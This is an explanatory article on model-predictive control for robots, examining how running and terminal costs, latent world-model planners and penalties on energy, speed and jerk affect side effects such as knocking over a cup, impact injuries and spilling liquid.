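# Running and terminal costs in model-predictive control as limits on a robot's side effects

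## How a model-predictive controller chooses a motion

Model-predictive control (MPC) steers a machine by predicting what it will do. The controller considers many possible sequences of actions, predicts the result of each, and carries out the start of the sequence with the lowest cost. Then it checks where the machine has ended up and plans again. Chemical engineers took up the method in the 1970s, and the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why it suited them. A chemical plant has limits, such as a maximum temperature, and MPC lets an engineer write those limits into the planning problem. A plant also changes slowly, so even the computers of the time could finish a plan before it was out of date. Robots need new plans much faster, and current hardware can often compute them tens or hundreds of times a second.

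A formula assigns each predicted motion a number called its cost, and lower is better. The controller chooses between motions using only this cost and fixed limits on what the robot may do. So if an arm reaching for one object could knock over another, any tendency to avoid that has to come from a term in the formula or from one of the limits. Engineers already include many terms for other reasons, such as saving energy or reducing strain on the motors, but it is much less clear how well those terms also protect nearby objects.

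### A cup in the way

Suppose a robot hand has to reach a box on a table, and a cup stands in front of the box. The cup has a mass of 0.3 kg, and the coefficient of friction between cup and table is 0.4. The hand can reach the same final position by two paths. If it goes straight, it pushes the cup 0.2 m across the table. If it goes over the cup, the motors have to raise 4 kg of arm by 0.15 m.

The shifted cup is a side effect, meaning a change to the surroundings that the task did not call for. The same 0.2 m shift would count as progress if the robot's task were to clear the table.

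### State, action, model, horizon

The state, written x, is the list of numbers that describes the situation at one moment. For an arm, it usually holds the joint angles and joint speeds. A designer can add the position of the cup, but the system must then measure and predict that position. If the designer leaves it out, no later calculation can depend on where the cup is.

The action, written u, is what the controller commands for one time step. It might be a set of motor torques, or a small displacement of the hand that a faster low-level controller turns into torques.

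The model is a function f that takes a state and an action and returns the next state: x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t). Engineers can write f by hand from the laws of mechanics, or they can train a neural network, called a world model, on recordings of robots in motion. *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, counts a network that generates plausible video of the future as a world model only if its predictions change with the robot's actions in a way that is useful for deciding what to do.

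The horizon H is the number of future steps the controller predicts each time it plans. Applying f H times in a row gives a predicted trajectory, called a rollout. Horizons are often short. In one navigation test in *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026), the planner predicted eight steps at four steps per second, or two seconds ahead.

### One planning cycle

With these four pieces in place, a cycle goes as follows:

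1. Measure the current state.
2. Propose candidate sequences of H actions.
3. Run the model forward from the current state under each candidate.
4. Compute the cost of each predicted trajectory, and use the costs to find better candidates, usually by repeating steps 2 to 4.
5. Execute the first action of the best sequence, throw the rest away, and go back to step 1.

The controller discards most of each plan and computes a new one from a fresh measurement. Gammelli and colleagues point out that this lets it react to surprises. If the cup slides further than the model predicted, the next plan can take that into account, provided the state includes the cup.

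In practice, the controller usually starts from its previous plan, shifted by one time step, and improves on it. This works as long as the previous plan was sensible all the way to its end. *Infinite-Horizon Model Predictive Control for Periodic Tasks with Contacts*, by Erez, Tassa and Todorov, describes a failure in a simulated one-legged hopping robot whose task was to keep moving forward at 1 m/s. Because landing slows the hopper down, the lowest-cost plan over a short horizon was to pull up the leg and delay landing for a few more time steps. As the horizon moved forward, landing became unavoidable, but by then the controller was starting from a plan that ended in a bizarre contortion. It had no time to find a better one, and the robot failed.

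### The cost

The total cost of a predicted trajectory has two parts:

J = φ(x_H) + Σ ℓ(x_t, u_t), with the sum running over t = 0, 1, …, H − 1.

The terminal cost φ depends only on the last predicted state. For the reaching task, a designer might use the squared distance between the hand and the box at step H. The controller computes the running cost ℓ at every step and adds up the values. The running cost can depend on the state, such as how fast the arm is moving, and on the action, such as how hard the motors are working.

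In control theory, a problem with only a terminal cost is in Mayer form, one with only a running cost is in Lagrange form, and one with both is in Bolza form. *Optimal control and numerical software* (2014) includes the standard theorem that the three are equivalent. The running cost can be moved into the terminal cost by adding a number to the state that starts at zero and increases by ℓ(x_t, u_t) at each step. At the end of the horizon, this number equals the whole sum, so the terminal cost can include it. This requires a state that keeps the running total, which a terminal cost that depends only on the final arrangement of objects does not include.

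It is tempting to think of the terminal cost as "the goal" and the running cost as "the price of getting there". That is often how designers use them, and the cup scene fits the pattern, but the formula doesn't require it. For the hopping robot Erez and colleagues put the whole task into the running cost:

ℓ = 10(v − 1)² + 0.1(h − 1)² + 0.01‖u‖²

Here v is the forward speed of the robot's centre of mass in metres per second, h is its height in metres, and u is the vector of motor commands. The numbers in front of the terms are weights that set how much each term counts relative to the others. Being 1 m/s off the target speed is penalized as much as being 10 m off the target height. The last term penalizes effort. The terminal cost in this design estimated the cost of everything that would happen after the horizon ended, which removed the incentive to postpone the landing. With it, the simulated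 robot recovered from virtually any push.

A model-predictive controller chooses the motion that minimises its cost, even if that motion has effects nobody thought about. The textbook by Gammelli and colleagues gives the example of a racing car whose only cost is lap time. The optimal driver uses full throttle and steers at the physical limit, which minimises the cost but is unpleasant for a passenger because the cost does not include comfort.

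### The cross-entropy method

The candidate sequences in step 2 of the cycle can be generated in many ways. Planners with learned models often use the cross-entropy method, which Reuven Rubinstein introduced in 1997. It is simple enough to follow by hand.

The method keeps a bell-shaped (Gaussian) probability distribution over action sequences, with a mean and a variance for each component of each action. The mean typically starts at zero and the variance at one, so the first candidates are more or less random movements. The planner draws N sequences from the distribution, rolls each one out through the model and computes its cost. It keeps the K lowest-cost sequences, called the elites, and replaces the distribution's mean and variance with theirs. The next round draws candidates from this narrower distribution. On a robot-arm task, the planner in *Learning Latent Action World Models In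 The Wild* drew 300 candidates per round, kept 10 and ran 15 rounds, for a total of 4,500 rollouts per executed action.

*Sample-Efficient and Smooth Cross-Entropy Method Model Predictive Control Using Deterministic Samples* (2025) notes that some planners return the best single sequence after the last round, while others return the mean of the distribution. The choice can matter around obstacles. If half of the elites swerve to the left of a cup and the other half to the right, their average goes straight into the cup. More rounds usually help, since the distribution tends to settle on one side.

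The method needs no derivatives. *Bilinear World Models* (2026) describes it as treating the learned model as a black box, since the planner needs only the cost of each rollout, however that cost is computed. A designer can therefore penalize side effects with a term that jumps, such as a fixed penalty for any contact. Planners that follow the gradient of the cost, the subject of *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025), get no guidance from a term that is flat on both sides of a jump.

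Costs affect the motion only through the ranking, so a penalty has no effect unless it changes which candidates end up among the elites. It also can't select a motion that the planner never sampled. In the cup scene, if no candidate lifts the hand high enough to clear the cup, the planner will choose among motions that hit it.

### Goal images and latent distance

Writing a terminal cost manually is easy when the goal is to put the robot's hand at given coordinates. It is harder when the goal is a folded towel or a tidy shelf, because someone has to define "folded" or "tidy" numerically and the robot has to measure it. Many recent planners avoid this problem by using a goal image, a picture of the desired end state.

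Comparing two pictures pixel by pixel would mostly pick up changes in lighting and other irrelevant detail. These planners therefore first pass each picture through an encoder, a neural network that compresses it into a list of numbers called the latent state. In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), which describes a video model from Meta and a robot planner that uses it, the encoder divides a camera frame into a 16 × 16 grid and represents each cell by 1,408 numbers. A second network, which Meta's researchers trained on about 62 hours of video of a robot arm, predicts how these numbers change under a given action. The planner encodes the current camera frame and the goal image, predicts the latent state at the end of the horizon, and computes

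J = ‖ẑ_H − z_g‖₁

where ẑ_H is the predicted latent state, z_g is the latent state of the goal image, and the bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences between the two. This is a terminal cost in the sense of the formula above, with no running cost beside it. Other planners square the differences or change the network, but keep the structure. *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (2026) uses the same recipe of terminal latent distance, cross-entropy search and replanning.

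Latent distance is a rough guide to physical distance. When the V-JEPA 2 researchers varied a single hand movement and plotted the cost, the lowest-cost movement was in the right direction but about half the true length. Replanning corrects much of this error. In three reaching tests on a real arm, the error shrank at every step, and the hand stopped within 4 cm of its target. But each action took 16 seconds to compute, with 800 candidates per round.

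The most recent system of this kind is larger. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, trained predictors of up to 8 billion parameters on recordings from 12 robot platforms. Each task came with one image of the final state and none of the intermediate stages. On a real arm, the largest model succeeded in 67% of grasps, 50% of lifts and 27% of pick-and-place attempts. Computing a multi-step plan still took several seconds on multiple graphics processors.

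Two of the paper's simulated tests resemble the cup scene. In one, the robot had the same pose in the start and goal images, and only an object on the table had moved. With the larger models, given enough training, the robot pushed the object towards its target, so the latent distance depends on objects as well as the robot. In the other test, a kitchen appliance blocked the direct way to the goal. With small models the hand got stuck on the near side, while with sufficiently trained models it went around. The hand had to go around because the appliance could not be moved, but a 0.3 kg cup gives way, so a plan that goes through it still gets the hand to the box.

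A planner that works toward a goal image can also use a running cost. Fung, Bachrach and colleagues (2025) write in *Embodied AI Agents*, an overview of Meta's research on the subject, that the cost of a plan can combine the distance to a goal with other penalties. The simplest candidates are generic penalties, which are running costs that depend only on the robot's own motion, effort and sensed forces and use no information about particular objects. The effort term in the hopping robot's cost is an example. A speed penalty would be easy to add to a planner like V-JEPA 2's, because its actions are small displacements of the hand, so the penalty can be computed without the world model. A penalty on contact force would be harder to add, because the world model predicts camera features and not forces.

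In the cup scene, a generic penalty would depend on the arm's speed, the effort of its motors and the force on the hand, but not on the cup's position. It would steer the arm over the top only if the straight path had a higher penalty for those quantities, whatever happened to the cup.

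## What the terminal cost sees and what a running cost adds

A controller with only a terminal cost φ(x_H) cannot distinguish two predicted trajectories that start in the same state and end in the same state x_H, because φ depends only on the last state. A generic penalty summed along each trajectory can distinguish them.

Huang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Traj-LeWM*, write this out for planners that work with latent states. If u and v are any two sequences of intermediate latent states between the same z_0 and the same z_H, then

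C(z_0, u_1, …, u_{H−1}, z_H) = C(z_0, v_1, …, v_{H−1}, z_H), where C = ‖z_H − z_g‖²

This property, endpoint invariance, does not depend on the quality of the world model. Even with a perfect model that predicted both paths correctly, the planner would assign them the same cost.

Ending in the same state is a strong condition, though. If a hand shoves a cup aside on its way to a box, the cup stands somewhere else at step H, so the end states differ. A planner that compares the last predicted frame with a goal image can detect this if the goal image shows the cup in its old place. Endpoint invariance matters most for disturbances that leave no trace in the last frame. A robot can slosh a full glass without spilling it, or lean on a shelf hard enough to strain the brackets, and the last frame will look the same as after a gentle motion.

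Even a side effect that is visible in the final state may add little to the terminal cost. In the 256-cell grid of *V-JEPA 2*, moving a cup from four cells to four others directly changes eight cells, about 3%, while the arm may fill dozens. *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Metrics* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied a simulated dot that moves between two rooms, where only the dot's position ever changes in the picture. The latent directions that encode this position accounted for less than 1% of the squared distance to the goal. If the robot's own position can contribute so little, a bystanding object's position may contribute even less.

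### How current planners score a plan

Planners in this family usually score only the endpoint. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main ones, including V-JEPA 2 and the earlier DINO-WM, which predicts the features of a ready-made image encoder. In all of them, the terminal cost is the size of the difference between the predicted and goal latent states, and it is the only signal guiding the planner toward the goal.

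*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) kept this recipe but used a much smaller network. The model has 15 million parameters, trains on one graphics processor in a few hours and compresses a whole frame into 192 numbers. Many later papers use it as a test bed. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) lists the settings of the released planner: 300 candidates per round, 30 elites, 30 rounds, and a horizon of five actions, each covering five steps of the simulated environment. The planner therefore looks 25 steps ahead and scores only the 25th. *PhyLatent* (2026) gives the same cost for this planner, the squared distance between the latent state at t + 25 and the goal.

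The model works one action at a time, so it has to predict four latent states before the last one. The planner then discards them. Scoring these states with a running cost would take hardly any extra computation, so scoring only the endpoint is a design choice that could easily be reversed.

*What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?* (Terver, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic study of such choices, but it leaves open whether to score the path as well as the endpoint. They varied the encoder, the predictor, the training and the search method, and compared two planning costs. The L2 distance (based on squared differences) beat the L1 distance (the sum of absolute differences) in all their planning setups. They note that the cost could depend on all the intermediate steps, but both versions they tested use only the last step. For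 some tasks they added the distance between predicted and desired readings of the robot's own joints, again at the last step.

V-JEPA 2 does restrict the path in one way, by having its planner consider only actions that move the hand at most about 13 cm. The stated reason is accuracy, since larger movements are rare in the training recordings and the model predicts them badly. The limit also happens to prevent one long sweep across a table, but a series of 13 cm steps can push an object just as far.

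*CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) is a partial exception. Its planner works at several time scales, and its cost sums the distance to the goal over several of the last predicted steps. In two manipulation tasks, the cost also penalizes low-level actions that depart from the plan made at the level above. Neither term would make the robot more careful with other objects.

### Scoring only the regions that should change

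The planner in *DDP-WM* computes its cost from only part of the last predicted frame. Yin, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue that comparing the whole predicted frame with the whole goal adds noise, because their encoder's features for a motionless patch of background shift slightly whenever something moves elsewhere in the picture. Their planner therefore compares the current camera image with the goal image pixel by pixel and builds a mask that is 1 where the two differ and 0 elsewhere. It multiplies the predicted and goal latent states by this mask before computing the distance between them, so that only the regions that need to change affect the cost.

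On Push-T, a standard test in which a small disc pushes a T-shaped block into a target position, the planner succeeded in 98% of attempts with the mask and 90% without it. Push-T contains only the disc and the block, so it could not have shown harm to other objects.

The mask would make a difference on a crowded table. Suppose the goal image shows a cup exactly where it stands now. Without the mask, a plan that moves the cup incurs a small penalty at the cup's old position and another at its new one. With the mask, neither position counts unless it lies in a region that has to change anyway, so the plan can leave the cup anywhere. If the planner rebuilds the mask each time it replans, the displaced cup appears as a new difference and pushing it back lowers the cost, but this doesn't help if the cup has already fallen off the table.

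An unmasked goal image includes a weak requirement to leave everything else as it is, along with background noise. Yin and colleagues removed both, which was clearly right for a task with no other objects.

### Turning a running cost into a terminal cost

Endpoint invariance might suggest that terminal costs are simply less expressive than running costs. But a running cost can always move into the terminal cost, as the equivalence of the Mayer and Bolza forms implies. All it takes is a running total s in the state:

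s_0 = 0, s_{t+1} = s_t + ℓ(x_t, u_t)

At the end, s_H is the whole sum. Now define an enlarged state X = (x, s), with the model

F(X, u) = (f(x, u), s + ℓ(x, u))

and the terminal cost Φ(X_H) = φ(x_H) + s_H. For every action sequence, Φ(X_H) is exactly the old total J. The ranking of the candidates stays the same, and so does the motion the planner picks.

For example, suppose a hand moves four units along a line in four steps, and the running cost is the square of each step. If the hand moves one unit per step, the accumulated cost s goes 1, 2, 3, 4. If it moves all four units in the first step and then waits, s goes 16, 16, 16, 16. Both paths end at position 4, but their enlarged final states are (4, 4) and (4, 16). Endpoint invariance still holds, though it no longer applies to these two paths because they end in different enlarged states.

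The difference between the two kinds of cost therefore depends on which variables the final state records. A goal image records where things are and how they look, but not the total energy used, the number of contacts or the highest force reached. Some physical processes leave visible traces, such as a puddle after a spill or a scratch after scraping. For these, the camera image can replace the extra number, as long as the trace is in view at step H.

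When a running cost depends only on the actions, as with the distance the hand travels, a latent planner can compute it exactly because it chose the actions itself. A cost that depends on predicted states inherits the model's errors, and the search tends to find actions that the model mispredicts. Liu and colleagues showed this for the distance to the goal by letting a planner improve its action sequences and executing them in a simulator from the same starting states. The true error fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first 10 improvement steps, then stalled at 22.8 after 30 steps and 23.4 after 90. The predicted error kept falling, so the gap between the two nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7. With a learned running cost on disturbance, the search would probably drift in the same way towards motions that the model wrongly predicts to be harmless.

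### Measuring progress and limiting harm

A running cost can measure progress, so the planner prefers motions that get the robot to its goal. It can also limit harm by penalizing something the designer doesn't want, however well the task is going. Both uses involve the same arithmetic. Most recent work on scoring whole paths in latent planners focuses on progress, because latent distance turned out to be a poor measure even of that.

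In the two-room test, a dot has to go through a doorway to reach a goal in the other room. You et al. found that LeWorldModel's planner succeeded in 91% of attempts when the goal was 25 steps away and 27% when it was 75 steps away. In every failure they examined, the dot got stuck in a region far from the goal where the latent distance was low. Changing the terminal cost from the straight-line latent distance to the length of the shortest route through a network of recorded latent states raised the 27% to 95%.

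Huang and colleagues added a running cost that scores the path itself. At each step, a small network computes a cost from the current latent state, the change from it to the next one, its difference from the goal and the time elapsed. The planner averages these costs over the path and adds the result to the endpoint distance. The researchers trained the network on pairs of trajectories to give the better one the lower cost. The better one was always a recorded expert trajectory. The worse one was either the same recording, with the wrong goal attached or noise added to its intermediate states, or a failure from running the planner with endpoint scoring only.

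With this learned path cost, success rose from 96% to 99% on Push-T, from 74% to 88% on moving a cube with a simulated arm, from 86% to 93% on reaching with a two-link arm, and from 87% to 94% in the two rooms. The path cost works better as a supplement to the endpoint distance than as a replacement for it. With the same trained model, success averaged over the four tasks was 89.0% with the endpoint distance alone, 80.3% with the path cost alone and 93.5% with both.

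Huang and colleagues also ran 20 short tasks on a real arm, where the original planner succeeded in 10 and the new one in 14. A run counted as successful if the arm came close enough to the goal position without a collision. Collisions ended four runs with the original planner and two with the new one, while runs that missed the target fell from six to four. A difference of two collisions is weak evidence of fewer side effects, and the researchers call the robot results preliminary. The training signal also gives no particular reason to expect fewer side effects, because none of the pairs marks a trajectory as worse for moving some other object. If the experts had routinely brushed cups aside, the learned cost would favour doing the same.

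The reachability metric of Li and colleagues also learns from recorded paths, but it produces a terminal cost. They trained a small network to estimate how many time steps separate two latent states from the same recording. The planner replaces the latent distance with the estimated steps from the predicted endpoint to the goal. On a hard set of two-room episodes with distant goals, this raised success from 7.0% to 97.0%. Success was 96.7% after they removed the test episodes from the training data, and 0% when they shuffled the labels. The estimate depends on which transitions the recordings contain. Success fell to 0% when they lacked doorway crossings and returned to 100% when enough crossings were added.

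Destrade, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Guided Action Planning with JEPA World Models*, make the connection to running costs explicit. They assign a cost of 1 to every step at which the robot is not yet at the goal, and train the encoder so that latent distance approximates the total remaining cost. In a maze, their best version succeeded in 63% of attempts, against 54% for the best standard model.

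All of these methods estimate how likely the robot is to arrive or how soon it will. The reported gains are in success and don't measure how much the robot disturbed on the way. A progress cost penalizes bumping into a wall, because that takes time, but barely penalizes pushing a light object out of the way.

### What happens when every step counts the distance to the goal

The simplest progress cost adds the distance to the goal at every step. It uses the same quantity as the terminal cost, but it changes which paths have the lowest total cost. Suppose the goal is 40 cm away, the horizon is eight steps, and the robot stays put once it arrives. All the paths in this table end exactly at the goal.

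| Path | Arrives at step | Terminal cost | Goal distance summed over steps 0 to 7 (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, 5 cm per step | 8 | 0 | 180 |
| Straight, 10 cm per step | 4 | 0 | 100 |
| Straight, 20 cm per step | 2 | 0 | 60 |
| Up 10 cm, across and down, 10 cm per step | 6 | 0 | 159 |

For a straight path of length D at v per step, the sum is D²/(2v) + D/2. Doubling the speed halves the first term, so the planner lowers its cost by moving as fast as its limits allow. The detour over the top has a cost 59 higher than the straight path at the same speed, because the robot takes more steps and its first step up takes it slightly further from the goal.

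With the terminal cost alone, the straight path and the detour score the same, and the planner takes whichever the search finds. Adding the summed distance, which is meant to improve planning, makes the straight path score better. If a light object stands in the way, the planner now favors hitting it, and hitting it fast. Any penalty meant to protect the object has to outweigh that 59 as well.

Summed costs can still be a reasonable choice. In *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, Vesessook and Yang found that running costs restored much of the lost performance across a set of standard tasks. A designer who adopts one for that reason should expect the robot to take a more direct route, and should check what stands along it.

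### Harm after the last predicted step

Neither kind of cost includes anything that happens after step H, unless the designer builds in an estimate of it. A longer horizon would help, but a learned model predicts each state from its own previous prediction, so errors build up. Terver and colleagues prove a bound on this growth. Let δ be the largest error the model makes in one step from a correct latent state, and let Λ be the largest factor by which one step can stretch an existing error. After H steps the error is at most

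δ (Λ^H − 1) / (Λ − 1)

With Λ = 1.2, the bound is 7.4δ after 5 steps and 472δ after 25. The error levels off if Λ is below 1, but a typical network's Λ is above 1 unless its designers take special measures.

A short horizon already hinders progress toward the goal. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (Mylonas and Spyropoulos, 2026) describes this in the two-room problem, where going to the doorway can raise the latent distance at first. If the horizon ends before the distance falls again, these necessary first steps look worse than actions that achieve nothing.

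The same cut-off also leaves out harm that happens after the last predicted step. If the hand nudges a vase off a table 0.75 m high, the vase takes about 0.39 seconds to fall. If it leaves the edge 0.2 seconds before the last predicted step, it is still intact in mid-air in the final state, so a running cost on breakage adds no penalty. The next plan will include the landing, but by then the robot can no longer prevent it.

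For a given horizon, the controller gets less warning of harm when it executes more actions between plans. Number the planned actions from 0 to H − 1. The model predicts the consequences of action k for H − k steps. If the controller executes K actions before planning again, the last of them has only H − K + 1 steps of predicted consequences. V-JEPA 2 executes one action per plan, so each executed action gets the full horizon. The released LeWorldModel planner has a horizon of five and executes all five actions, so the last has only one step of predicted consequences. If that action causes harm that takes more than one step to appear, the harm enters the cost only after the robot has taken the action.

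Vesessook and Yang describe a related mismatch, in which a planner scores the state at step H but replans after K steps, so it may score a state the robot never reaches. Performance on Push-T and in the two rooms recovered when the planner scored the state at step K instead. For limiting side effects, this change makes the cost worse, because it then leaves out everything predicted between K and H, unless a separate running cost still covers those steps.

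The simulated hopping robot of Erez and colleagues avoided this kind of trap with a terminal cost that estimated all future cost. Destrade and colleagues similarly use a terminal cost that estimates the time to the goal. In principle, a designer could train an estimate of future damage in the same way, so that a vase in mid-air already counts as broken. The training data would have to show which states lead to damage. LeWorldModel learns from recordings that contain only camera images and actions, so someone would first have to mark what broke in them.

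## Penalties on energy, speed and jerk

Generic penalties on a robot's motion usually apply to effort, energy, speed, acceleration, jerk or time. Some make the robot gentler with what it hits or carries, but the energy penalty makes pushing the cup more attractive.

| Penalty | Charge at each step | Usual purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Squared control effort | uᵀRu | Low motor torque and heating, or low fuel use |
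| Mechanical work | Σᵢ abs(τᵢωᵢ) Δt | Low energy use |
| Squared speed | ‖v‖² | Slow, controlled motion |
| Squared acceleration | ‖a‖² | Low inertial forces on the arm and its load |
| Squared jerk | ‖j‖² | Smoothness, less vibration and wear, human-like reaching |
| Time | a constant c until the robot arrives | Productivity |

The vector u contains the motor torques, and R is a matrix of weights, one per motor. In the second row, τᵢ is the torque at joint i, ωᵢ is the speed at which the joint turns, and Δt is the length of a step. The velocity, acceleration and jerk of the hand are v, a and j, though some designers penalize those of the joints instead. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, which a passenger feels as a lurch when the driver suddenly brakes.

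Effort and work differ most when the arm holds still. An outstretched arm holding a load does no mechanical work because its joints do not turn, but its motors keep drawing current and heat up. Squared torque roughly tracks that heating. In practice the effort term often has a small weight. Erez, Kolev and Todorov, in *Receding-horizon online optimization for dexterous object manipulation*, used four small robot arms as fingers to lift a 200-gram cylinder. Their running cost gave a weight of 1 to the cylinder's position error, tilt and height error, and 0.001 to the squared torques.

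Without the absolute value in the work penalty, the energy the motors put into raising an arm would cancel against the energy gravity returns on the way down, even if the robot turns all of the returned energy into heat. *The Inactivation Principle* (Berret, Darlot and colleagues, 2008) included this absolute work in a cost function meant to explain how people plan arm movements.

Robot trajectory planners most often minimise travel time and jerk, according to a paper on velocity planning by Guarino Lo Bianco. These two goals conflict because a robot has to accelerate and brake harder to finish sooner.

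### The minimum-jerk motion

For a simple reach, the motion with the least jerk has an exact formula. Suppose the hand has to travel a distance D in a time T, with zero speed and zero acceleration at both ends. Minimising the integral of squared jerk requires the sixth derivative of position to be zero, so the position is a polynomial of degree five. The six end conditions fix its six coefficients:

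x = D(10s³ − 15s⁴ + 6s⁵), with s = t/T

The speed is the derivative of this, (D/T)(30s² − 60s³ + 30s⁴). It is bell-shaped and peaks halfway through the motion at 1.875 D/T. The highest acceleration is about 5.77 D/T², as *Smooth steps and minimal jerk* (2020), on Wilbert's website, also gives. The jerk is (60D/T³)(1 − 6s + 6s²), and the integral of its square over the whole motion is 720 D²/T⁵.

For a reach of 0.4 m, the formulas give:

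| Duration | Peak speed | Peak acceleration | Integrated squared speed | Integrated squared jerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 1.5 m/s | 9.2 m/s² | 0.46 m²/s | 3,686 m²/s⁵ |
| 1 s | 0.75 m/s | 2.3 m/s² | 0.23 m²/s | 115 m²/s⁵ |
| 2 s | 0.375 m/s | 0.58 m/s² | 0.11 m²/s | 3.6 m²/s⁵ |

Doubling the duration of a motion halves its peak speed and divides its integrated squared jerk by 32. A jerk penalty is therefore very large for very fast motions and has almost no influence on slow ones.

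The formula comes from research on people. Neville Hogan and colleagues proposed that the nervous system minimises jerk when it plans a reach, and *Invariant properties of upper limb movement trajectory control* starts from this theory. In simple reaches, such as those across a horizontal plane with the wrist fixed, the hand moves almost straight and its speed follows a bell-shaped curve. Katayama (2025) notes in *Computational model to reproduce fingertip trajectories and arm postures* that the minimum-jerk model reproduces both features.

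Minimum jerk fits less well when the whole body moves. *An Optimization-Based Model for Full-body Reaching Movements* (2011) compared several cost functions with the average movements of 15 people reaching for targets at different heights. Seen from the side and from the front, the hand followed a clearly curved path. A simulated body reproduced this curve under each of four costs, but the minimum-jerk formula predicted a straight line from every angle. Seen from above, minimum jerk was among the best fits, while a cost on power curved the path too much.

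The smoothest motion between two points is a straight line, so a robot that follows it will hit anything standing in the way.

### Speed and the energy of an impact

Slow motion does reduce the damage when a robot hits something. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, derive the relationship that safety standards use for collisions between robots and people. They treat the robot as a mass m_R moving at speed v, the body part as a mass m_H at rest, and the tissue between them as a spring. The spring compresses until both masses move at the same speed. At that moment it has stored

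ΔK = ½ · m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H) · v²

A robot's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed. For example, a 3 kg robot moving at 1 m/s has 1.5 J. If it hits a 1 kg body part that is free to move, the two reach a common speed of 0.75 m/s and the tissue absorbs 0.375 J. If a wall holds the body part in place, the tissue absorbs all 1.5 J.

The same model applies roughly to the cup. If the arm acts as a 4 kg mass and hits the 0.3 kg cup, the contact absorbs about 0.08 J at 0.75 m/s and 0.31 J at 1.5 m/s. If the cup stands against a wall, the contact absorbs 1.1 J at 0.75 m/s, about 14 times as much as without the wall. The speed penalty is the same in both cases because it depends only on the arm.

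Injury experiments show that speed has a strong effect. Kirschner, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets*, swung metal impactors at pig feet, which stood in for human hands, in 720 tests at nominal speeds from 0.25 to 2 m/s. The impactors had the effective mass of a lightweight robot, 3 to 9 kg, and the foot hung from a pendulum so that it could recoil. The most dangerous shape, a pointed metal corner, cut the skin in 54.2% of impacts at speeds up to 2 m/s, 25.0% at speeds up to 1 m/s and none below 0.5 m/s. With a heavier pendulum, representing more of the arm, 16.7% of impacts below 0.5 m/s still cut the skin.

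The shape of the impactor also mattered. At speeds up to 1 m/s with the lighter pendulum, a blunter wedge caused no cuts. A speed penalty would be the same for a robot carrying a knife as for one carrying a sponge at the same speed.

Peak force rises more gradually with speed than energy does. In the spring model it is proportional to speed, and low-speed measurements come close to that. *A Modular Variable Stiffness Co‐Bot System Achieving Tasks Flexibility and Contact Compliance* describes a food-delivering robot that ran into obstacles placed in its path. Its peak contact force was 3.93 N at 40 mm/s, 4.82 N at 50 mm/s and 5.38 N at 60 mm/s, so a 50% increase in speed raised the force by 37%.

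The forces are much larger at the speeds of industrial arms. In *SkinAxis*, Ferrentino, Amighi and colleagues (2026) tested soft covers for a robot arm by driving it into a model of a human head at 0.2, 0.6 and 1 m/s. The peak force rose markedly with speed. Their main design reduced it by about 45% at 1 m/s, to 223 N, which implies around 400 N for the bare arm, but by only 6.5% at 0.2 m/s. Padding and low speed therefore partly substitute for each other, and padding still reduces the force when the planner chooses a fast motion.

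A squared-speed penalty on the hand has the same form as impact energy but leaves out the arm's effective mass, which depends on posture and the direction of impact. Zanella and colleagues discuss the rule in the technical specification ISO/TS 15066, which estimates this mass as the payload plus half the moving mass. The estimate is too high in some postures, which slows the robot needlessly, and too low in others. A penalty on the hand's speed also does not restrain the elbow, which a seven-joint arm can swing while its hand stays still. A designer can address both problems by penalizing the kinetic energy of the whole arm, ½ q̇ᵀM(q)q̇, where q is the list of joint angles, q̇ their rates of change and M(q) the arm's inertia matrix.

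Even a cap on that energy would not rule out injury. Zanella and colleagues point out that a needle and a foam ball can deliver the same energy with very different results, and that a robot can release a permitted amount of energy dangerously fast. They also note that the 2025 revision of the industrial robot standard ISO 10218-2 no longer treats robots as collaborative, only applications. The same arm at the same speed can be safe in one workplace and unsafe in another.

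### Spilling and slipping

Acceleration and jerk penalties are most useful for protecting the things a robot carries. If a container accelerates steadily at a rate a, the liquid surface tilts by an angle whose tangent is a/g, where g is gravitational acceleration (9.81 m/s²). A tilt of 5° corresponds to 0.86 m/s², and a minimum-jerk reach of 0.4 m stays below that if it takes at least 1.64 seconds. Real liquids are harder to carry than this calculation suggests because they slosh when the acceleration changes. A dry object on a flat tray with a friction coefficient of 0.4 starts to slide at 3.9 m/s², so the same reach has to take at least 0.77 seconds to keep the object from sliding.

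Hynninen and Kyrki (2026), in *Model-Predictive Spill-Free Emergency Stopping for Liquid-Manipulating Robots*, tested how far generic penalties go with real water. Their robot arm held a cylindrical container, 80 mm across, and had to stop suddenly in the middle of a movement. The controller planned two seconds ahead, 20 times per second. Its running cost was

‖v‖² + 0.1‖j‖²

plus a heavy charge for letting the water surface tilt more than about 5° relative to the container. To predict the tilt, the controller treated the water as a swinging pendulum. The comparison controller had the same speed and jerk terms but no model of the water and no tilt charge. The researchers filmed the container and measured the largest tilt at three water depths and two stopping points.

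At the first stopping point, the water tilted by 21.3° to 26.4° with the generic penalties alone and by 5.0° to 5.9° with the water model. Stopping with the water model took about one second instead of 0.7. At the second stopping point, the tilt was 8.3° to 9.6° with the generic penalties and 5.0° to 6.2° with the water model, and both controllers took about 0.7 seconds.

The speed penalty contributed to the problem in this task. Although this penalty makes a robot approach an object slowly, it also makes the robot stop abruptly. The robot was already moving and had no target position, so it could best reduce the sum of squared speeds by braking as hard as the jerk term and the motor limits allowed. A larger weight on jerk would have softened the braking but made the stop longer. Hynninen and Kyrki kept this weight the same in both controllers so that any difference would come from the water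 model.

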